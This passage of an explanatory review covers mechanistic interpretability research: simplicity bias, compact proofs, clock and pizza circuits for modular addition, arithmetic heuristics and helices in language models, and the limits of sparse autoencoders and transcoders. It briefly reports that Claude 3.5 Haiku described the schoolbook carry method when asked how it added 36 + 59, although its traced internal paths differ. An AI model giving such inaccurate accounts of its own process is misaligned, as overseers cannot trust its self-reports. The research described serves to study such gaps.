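Mingard and colleagues then weakened this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, and trained both versions of the network on half of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and picking one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other half. When the function to be learned was simple, the ordinary network did much better on the other half than the network with the weaker bias. Both did badly when the function was very complex. The weaker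 bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but complex functions are so numerous that the network mostly produced those. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also made more errors when the researchers weakened the bias.

Other research links training to simplicity. Some networks memorize their training examples long before they abruptly start to do well on new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network's description length usually falls when this change happens. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping parameters small during training, a common practice, already strongly favors functions with short programs.

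These results give researchers some reason to expect, before they look inside a network, that it computes a simple function if the task allows one. A network that has learned the world's capitals can't compute a function simpler than the list of capitals. Mingard and colleagues also worked with small classifiers, and think that much of the success of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases introduced by the training procedure.

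A network can also compute a simple function in a complicated way, so a short program for the function doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the mechanism. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. A programmer can write this in one line, but the network represents each number as positions on a few waves of different frequencies. To combine the waves, it works out the area under a curve, with each of its 512 neurons contributing the area of one thin rectangle. "It adds the numbers and takes the remainder" predicts the outputs correctly but describes none of these steps.

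### The training recipe as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording argue that, for now, people understand networks best through the recipe that produced them, meaning the architecture, learning rule, objective and data. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, while the trained network has millions of parameters.

Two games illustrate why a trained network may have no short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list of rules is known for Go. People have written instruction books for it, but however many rules a player learns, there are still many more worth learning. Recognizing objects may be more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones.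 No general principle implies these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them.

The recipe is useful because someone who knows it can change it and predict roughly what will happen. It also explains why a network learned about balloons at all, but it doesn't reveal what the network learned. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone who heard the training images and their labels read out wouldn't meaningfully understand them. The recipe is short only if its length excludes the training data. A hundred lines of code might take 5 kilobytes, while the text used to train a large language model can take terabytes.

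Someone who knows the training recipe also has to look inside the network to find out how it works. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks for clock addition in the same way, changing only the random starting point and the random choice of training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation by rectangles requires. In 24 others, ten or more neurons used different main frequencies for the two.

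Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend a newer version of this approach in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that every part of the recipe is explicit and that researchers can measure everything that happens in training. They want a theory that predicts broad statistics, such as how a network's error falls as the network and its training data grow. They don't aim to describe every parameter, because a description that complete would be as large as the network itself. They expect this work to proceed alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does alongside biology. A developer could use such a theory to decide how large a model to train, but probably not to predict whether that model will misbehave when a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

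### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. They turned explanations of a network into mathematical proofs that the network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. They defined a proof's length as the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. A good explanation should allow a short proof of high accuracy.

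The network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no neurons and about 8,000 parameters. It took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 31, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so 31 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

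A *brute-force* proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. For the input 50, 12, 31, 7, the proof checks inputs made only from 50, 7 and 12, and inputs made only from 50, 7 and 31. Both sets include 7 because the network gives its answer at the last position. If the network answers 50 on all of these inputs, it must also answer 50 on the original, so the proof needs to consider only three different numbers at a time. The accuracy it certifies is lower than the true accuracy because it counts an input as wrong whenever the network gets any of the simplified inputs wrong, even if the network gets the original right.

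A still shorter proof considers only two numbers at a time. It relies on the head paying little attention to numbers well below the largest, so it groups those numbers together and assumes each one is the worst member of the group.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it certifies | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
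| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The network's accuracy is the same in every row, but the proofs differ in how much of it they guarantee. Going from brute force to three numbers makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

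The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions are right. Brute force leaves one for every combination of input and possible answer. Even the shortest proof in the table leaves about 8,000, roughly as many as the network has parameters, so the two-sentence account above of the mechanism omits a lot.

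Better understanding can also improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the same number y. When y is 0, they contribute 5 and 1 to the score of the right answer, and when y is 1, they contribute 1 and 5, so the total is always 6. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2, because it allows y to be 0 and 1 at once. The researchers avoided much of this loss by moving the portion of one part that depends only on y into the calculation for the other. Without this step, the two-number proof took about the same number of operations but certified only 34.9%.

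Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Some of these proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and they certified a higher accuracy for networks that came closer to meeting that assumption. The clearest of these trends was moderate, with an R² of 0.41. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and works for explanations that researchers have found in other ways. The method is still mainly a way of grading explanations, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

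### How small errors compound

A proof must hold on every input, so when an explanation omits parts of a network, the proof has to assume that those parts take the values that do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*.

Assuming that errors combine in the worst possible way can greatly weaken a proof when the errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues studied an attention head whose preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several tables of parameters together. They could replace the final product with one simple pattern and lose little. When they simplified each table separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof could guarantee almost nothing.

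Deeper networks make this worse. If each layer can at most double an existing error and adds a new one of up to 0.01, the largest possible error after n layers is

0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1).

After ten layers, the worst-case error is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer. Real errors usually point in different directions and partly cancel. If a hundred errors of 0.01 add up with random signs, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it includes a reason why the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason, and that the only way to establish the cancellation is to do the whole calculation.

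They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates could be much shorter but would not provide the assurance about rare inputs that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider most important for safety.

### Later work on proofs

Gross and colleagues' network had no neurons, which are harder to handle because each one switches on or off depending on all its inputs. Yip and colleagues extended the method to the neurons in their clock-addition networks. They proved an upper limit on the error in the neurons' estimate of the area without trying every pair of numbers, using a calculation whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In the network they studied most closely, the real error was 3% to 5% of the area, depending on the frequency, but they could prove only that it was below 48% to 70%.

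A limit below 100% still shows that the explanation captures something. The gap remains because excess area in one part of the curve partly cancels a shortfall in the next, and the researchers found no efficient way to include this cancellation in the proof. In a 2025 study of networks that learn a related family of mathematical operations, Wu and others found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

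All these proofs took people a lot of work to design for one network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a network that finds a single list of features for several layers at once. Applied to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful guarantees for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the effect on a neuron. Penalizing such overlaps during training raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activity about 20% worse.

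Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how far a replacement model can depart from one layer of GPT-2 when someone swaps words in a sentence for synonyms. The guaranteed limits are loose, especially in the later layers. Part of this looseness reflects real errors, since a direct search for bad inputs also found larger ones there. Ladner and Althoff certify each layer separately because current tools can't follow a set of rewordings through an entire language model.

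## One algorithm or many rules of thumb: the case of arithmetic

Adding two numbers takes one line to describe, but researchers have proposed several different explanations of how neural networks do it. Arithmetic is a useful test because the right answer is always known and people already know several methods a network might use. A short explanation should be at least as likely to work for arithmetic as for any other task.

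### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on *modular addition*, in which it adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Yip and colleagues later studied the same task with 59 in place of 113. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds the two angles.

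A network can store a position on a circle as the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles, it then has to multiply:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On an ordinary clock each hour spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock, three hours after ten.

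The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the calculated position. The correct answer, one o'clock, scores 1 and two o'clock scores 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong hour. Adding the scores from a second clock, on which each hour moves the hand 150°, makes this less likely.

| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
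|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30° clock | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150° clock | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer leads by 0.13 with one clock and by 1 with both. The real network used five clocks, each with a different one of the 56 possible step sizes, or *frequencies*.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula with one cosine for each of the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. When they kept only these five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network slightly worse. The account is weakest on the multiplication. They showed that the cosine and sine of the summed angle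 are present in the neurons, but they couldn't isolate the step that produces them.

The explanation also let researchers see the mechanism forming before it affected the network's outputs. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of them right, but it failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the clock mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers. At pass 9,000, someone who looked only at outputs would have said that the network had memorized its examples, and would have had no reason to expect the jump. But the measurement works mainly in hindsight because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically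 derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Some had ordinary attention. Others had constant attention, which weighted both numbers equally whatever they were. Constant attention can't help with the multiplication that the clock method needs, but the networks that had it still learned the task.

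They averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to one o'clock, lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Doubling either angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to. That divides the disc into slices, hence the name *pizza*. The method uses absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons, and needs no multiplication.

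The pizza method, unlike the clock method, has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on the difference between the two inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention got every answer right.

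The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The clock formula did that well, despite being wrong for this network, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. A figure like 75% therefore means little until someone has tried a rival explanation on the same network.

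Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock, with possible hybrids in between. Together, the two algorithms account for only a minority of the networks. Among one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves for later study.

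Later work has disputed that there were two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to each group of neurons that share a frequency formed a filled disc, as the pizza method requires, whereas the clock method should produce a ring. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found that those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable, on their measure, from those with ordinary attention. They also proved that a clock can't arise in the first layer if each neuron simply adds a wave in one input to a wave in the other, as the neurons they observed roughly did.

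An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), goes further and describes all these networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a set and only 10 is in both sets. On this account, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and a few frequencies together single out one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the number one divides by, and the trained networks fitted that prediction well.

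These results don't show that Zhong and colleagues measured anything wrongly. The disagreement is partly about how different two mechanisms must be before they count as two algorithms. The description by McCracken and colleagues leaves out how each network finds its sets. That omission lets it cover more networks, but also means it doesn't predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong. "It adds and takes the remainder" is enough for someone who only wants to predict the outputs of an intact network. "It rotates a clock" is more detailed, but anyone who generalized it from one network to the rest would have been wrong about many of them.

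Researchers have since reported related wave patterns in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes them in image generators trained to draw the answers to modular arithmetic problems. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes them in models trained on modular arithmetic written in several invented languages.

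### Two explanations of group operations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. One element changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an element that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams studied small networks trained on groups like this and gave different explanations of how the networks work.

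Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the clock algorithm from modular addition to other groups, such as rearrangements of a list. Each rearrangement can be represented as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The paper proposes that the network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and compares the product with every possible answer. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in output scores in eight networks trained on modular addition, but only 46% to 68% in four networks trained on other groups.

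Stander and co-authors, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), found that neurons sort rearrangements into sets. One set might contain the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to second place. A neuron for this set is inactive when the combined rearrangement belongs to it, and otherwise raises the score of every answer outside the set. Every active neuron therefore raises the score of the right answer, but only some of them raise the score of any given wrong answer.

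Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and co-authors had treated the neurons' part in the multiplication as a black box. The account by Stander and co-authors fitted many possible parameter settings, including some that would give wrong answers.

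Wu and colleagues found the missing structure. For rearrangements of five objects, the most common matrices act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced arrows, and every rearrangement swaps the arrows around. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of arrows, so 5 × 5 = 25 neurons make a complete set. With a complete set, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

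They preferred this account partly because it implies both earlier ones. They proved the converse too, that a neuron with both earlier properties must have the new one. The account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The first needs 5 arrows and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons. Training therefore favored the simpler option, if simplicity is measured in neurons rather than dimensions.

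The third reason came from compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than checking every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-object group. Proofs built on the arrows guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and ran about three times as fast as checking all 14,400 input pairs. Proofs built on the sets guaranteed nothing for any network. They acknowledge that a proof can also fail because the mathematical version of a sound explanation is too pessimistic.

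The new account also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of these were built differently, for example with some pairs of arrows missing. Yet every network in the study, including the ones that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, had both properties that the earlier teams had found. The earlier explanations were short and true of all the networks, but they left out too much to show why the networks get the right answer. Experiments that altered the network's activity had not revealed this. When Wu and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network that the set explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation.

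### Heuristics in language models

Each network discussed so far learned only one task. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums occur in ordinary text, and its training does not reward it for learning a general method.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-J (6 billion). The prompts were short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". They first used activation patching to find a circuit, which in the smaller Llama reached 96% of the full model's performance on their measure. Then they examined the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers.

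Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the problem. One was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. The paper calls the whole collection a *bag of heuristics*. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can narrow it down. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those from 140 to 160, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

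A computer program sorted 91% of the important neurons in the smaller Llama into the listed types. To test whether the types mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type and compared problems that fit its pattern with problems that don't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that fit, and usually by less on the others. It didn't fall further because other rules still support the answer.

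The 96% measures the circuit, regardless of what its neurons do, and the 91% is the share of neurons that fit a type, meaning they overlap with the expected pattern by more than 60%. Neither is the share of the model's arithmetic that the heuristics reproduce. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that people chose the types after looking at the neurons.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. For example, the numbers 36 and 46 are in the same place on the circle that repeats every 10, and 36 and 38 are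 in the same place on the circle that repeats every 2.

To check that GPT-J uses this shape, they replaced its activity for one of the numbers with the fitted helix and measured how far the right answer's score recovered. The helix restored 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the standard summary did better, restoring 6.7 points to the helix's 5.2.

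In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the model builds the sum by rotation, as on Nanda's clocks. Waves they fitted to the most important 1% of neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the real neurons. But they couldn't find the rotation step, and they said rotation might be one of several methods. The helix of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

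The much shorter description "the model gives the correct sum" does better by one standard. It is true of 98% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 80.5% of GPT-J's and 77.2% of Pythia's, without describing the mechanism. A mechanistic explanation therefore has to justify its extra length in some other way, such as by explaining the wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on sums that the models got right. Nikankin and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, and found that the heuristic neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less when the model was wrong, although more of those neurons matched the problem.

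### A rough path and an exact path

Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum, 36 + 59, in the same study that traced the Dallas example. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influence which others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail.

The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimates the answer as something near 92. The other handles the last digits, using features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which lead to an answer ending in 5. Combining the paths gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This is efficient because the estimate can be wrong by up to 4 in either direction without changing the answer. The same last-digit features were also active when the model worked out a journal's publication year from its volume number, so they aren't specific to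 written sums.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That simple algorithm gives the right answer on every sum, but it doesn't match the paths in the graph. The analysis covers individual prompts, so the share of Claude's arithmetic that it reproduces was not measured.

### Whether the accounts conflict

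The accounts can't differ only because the studies used different models, since GPT-J and Pythia appear in two of them. The accounts also overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic in Nikankin's terms, but it also reads the circle that repeats every 10, and in Claude it would belong to the exact path. Neurons that respond to a range of answers resemble those in Claude's rough path. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them.

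Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one general operation, and the experiments so far don't settle it. If each neuron is a separate rule, switching off the neurons for results ending in 8 should mainly reduce accuracy on problems with those results. But the same would happen if those neurons were one section of a complete circle that the model rotates. A better test would be to use each account to predict which sums a model gets wrong.

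Research from 2026 supports the idea of shared parts more than that of a single algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses its addition machinery for questions about cycles such as the months of the year. The circles it uses repeat every 2, 5 and 10, rather than every 12 as one might expect for months. The researchers found these circles using only addition problems, but could steer the model's answers to the cyclic questions by changing the activity on them. A short account of addition therefore also covers tasks the researchers did not use to find it.

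*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can develop similar representations of numbers that function in fundamentally different ways. In models trained on addition from scratch, the method depended on how the text was split into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to work out each one as a remainder after dividing by 1,000, and it develops circular representations of numbers. If the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and which one a model learns depends on the training algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open". A claim about how a model adds therefore has to specify the length of the numbers and how the model splits them into tokens.

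## Sparse parts and the unexplained remainder

When researchers looked for how a network adds, they already knew several ways to add. For most of what a language model does, nobody has such a list of candidates, so researchers use automatic methods to divide the network into parts. The main methods all favour divisions in which each input uses only a few parts. None of them reproduces the whole network, and the activity or performance that the parts fail to reproduce is called the *unexplained remainder*.

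### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector of activations, x, by adding up its features' directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, in proportion to their strengths, z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimize the average of

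‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses.

Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength 3, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, with length 1. The loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest when z = 3 − λ/2. The autoencoder gives a strength of 2.5 when λ = 1 and 1 when λ = 4, and the feature is off when λ is 6 or more. Raising the penalty therefore leaves fewer features active, understates the strength of those that remain, and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs avoid the understatement by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but someone still has to choose that number.

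### Splitting and absorption

The penalty rewards any arrangement that uses fewer features at once, whether or not the network is arranged that way. One result is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, that became three features in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate features for words beginning with a capital L and a small l, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single feature.

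A larger dictionary can also combine features, for example into a single feature for French text about food, even when the combination adds nothing. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, nine features can cover every combination, so a blue square needs one active feature instead of two.

Leask and colleagues tested whether any size of dictionary gives the right list of features. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from a larger one to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller one had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated what it already had. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, to see whether they were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down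 into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the features in large ones are often not basic units. The researchers concluded that the choice of size is subjective and recommended trying several for each task.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and found a feature that seemed to stand for words beginning with S. It was active on nearly all the S-words they tested but inactive on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A narrower feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers switched off the narrower feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off had little effect if they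 first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

The penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation contains each with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each takes a combined strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the activation exactly with strength √2, about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues confirmed that an autoencoder finds the true features when they occur independently, and absorbs one into the other when one occurs only if the other does. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

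Someone who reads the label "starts with S" and sees that the feature is off for "short" will conclude that the model isn't representing the word's first letter. The label isn't detailed enough to support that conclusion, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because the reconstruction can be perfect.

### The part that autoencoders miss

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula could predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activation in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The formula accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and typically for about half of the error vector itself. Random noise, which researchers could reasonably ignore, would not be predictable in this way. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller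 ones.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into the half that a linear formula predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary will never remove it. An autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error did worse than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to discard. Predicting the error from the features of earlier layers reduced the nonlinear part more than choosing the active features better did. This suggests that some of the remainder is a product of the method.

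A small remainder doesn't show that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining features from a known list of 3,200. Each activation contained about 20 features, and some features appeared much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

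They also trained restricted autoencoders on real language models. In some, the feature directions had to stay at or near their random starting values. In others, the patterns that switch features on were random. These did about as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, on an automatic test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and 0.73, against 0.72, on a test of changing one fact in the model without disturbing others. Good scores on the usual tests therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

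### Replacement models

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but not the step that produced them. A *transcoder* is a similar network that predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, using a few features at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and every later one. They trained versions for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, again adding a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

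Substituting the transcoder for all the neuron layers, while keeping the original attention heads, gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens that are too easy to be interesting. The match rate varies greatly with the prompts and the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model's replacement, on prompts from a narrow set of tasks.

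Errors in early layers also spoil the inputs to later ones. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which takes its attention patterns from the original model's run. At every layer and token they add an *error node*, which supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence for the explanation because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the match depends on the error nodes supplying everything the transcoders failed to capture.

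The local model is the basis for an *attribution graph*, the kind of diagram that showed the two paths for 36 + 59. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible answers. Each link shows how much one node adds directly to another, so a feature's input is the sum of the links into it. Error nodes have links out but none in, and no one knows what they represent.

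Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. Replacement is the harder test because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 10% of its input from errors and the path back to the prompt goes through three nodes, only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence comes from the prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports completeness of 0.902 and replacement of 0.617 for a newer design that beat the three others tested in the paper. Comparing the two papers' figures doesn't show which design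 is better, because the scores also depend on the model and the prompts.

### From the graph to the published diagram

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and links with the most influence on the answer. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four settings, counting each removed node as an error:

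| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

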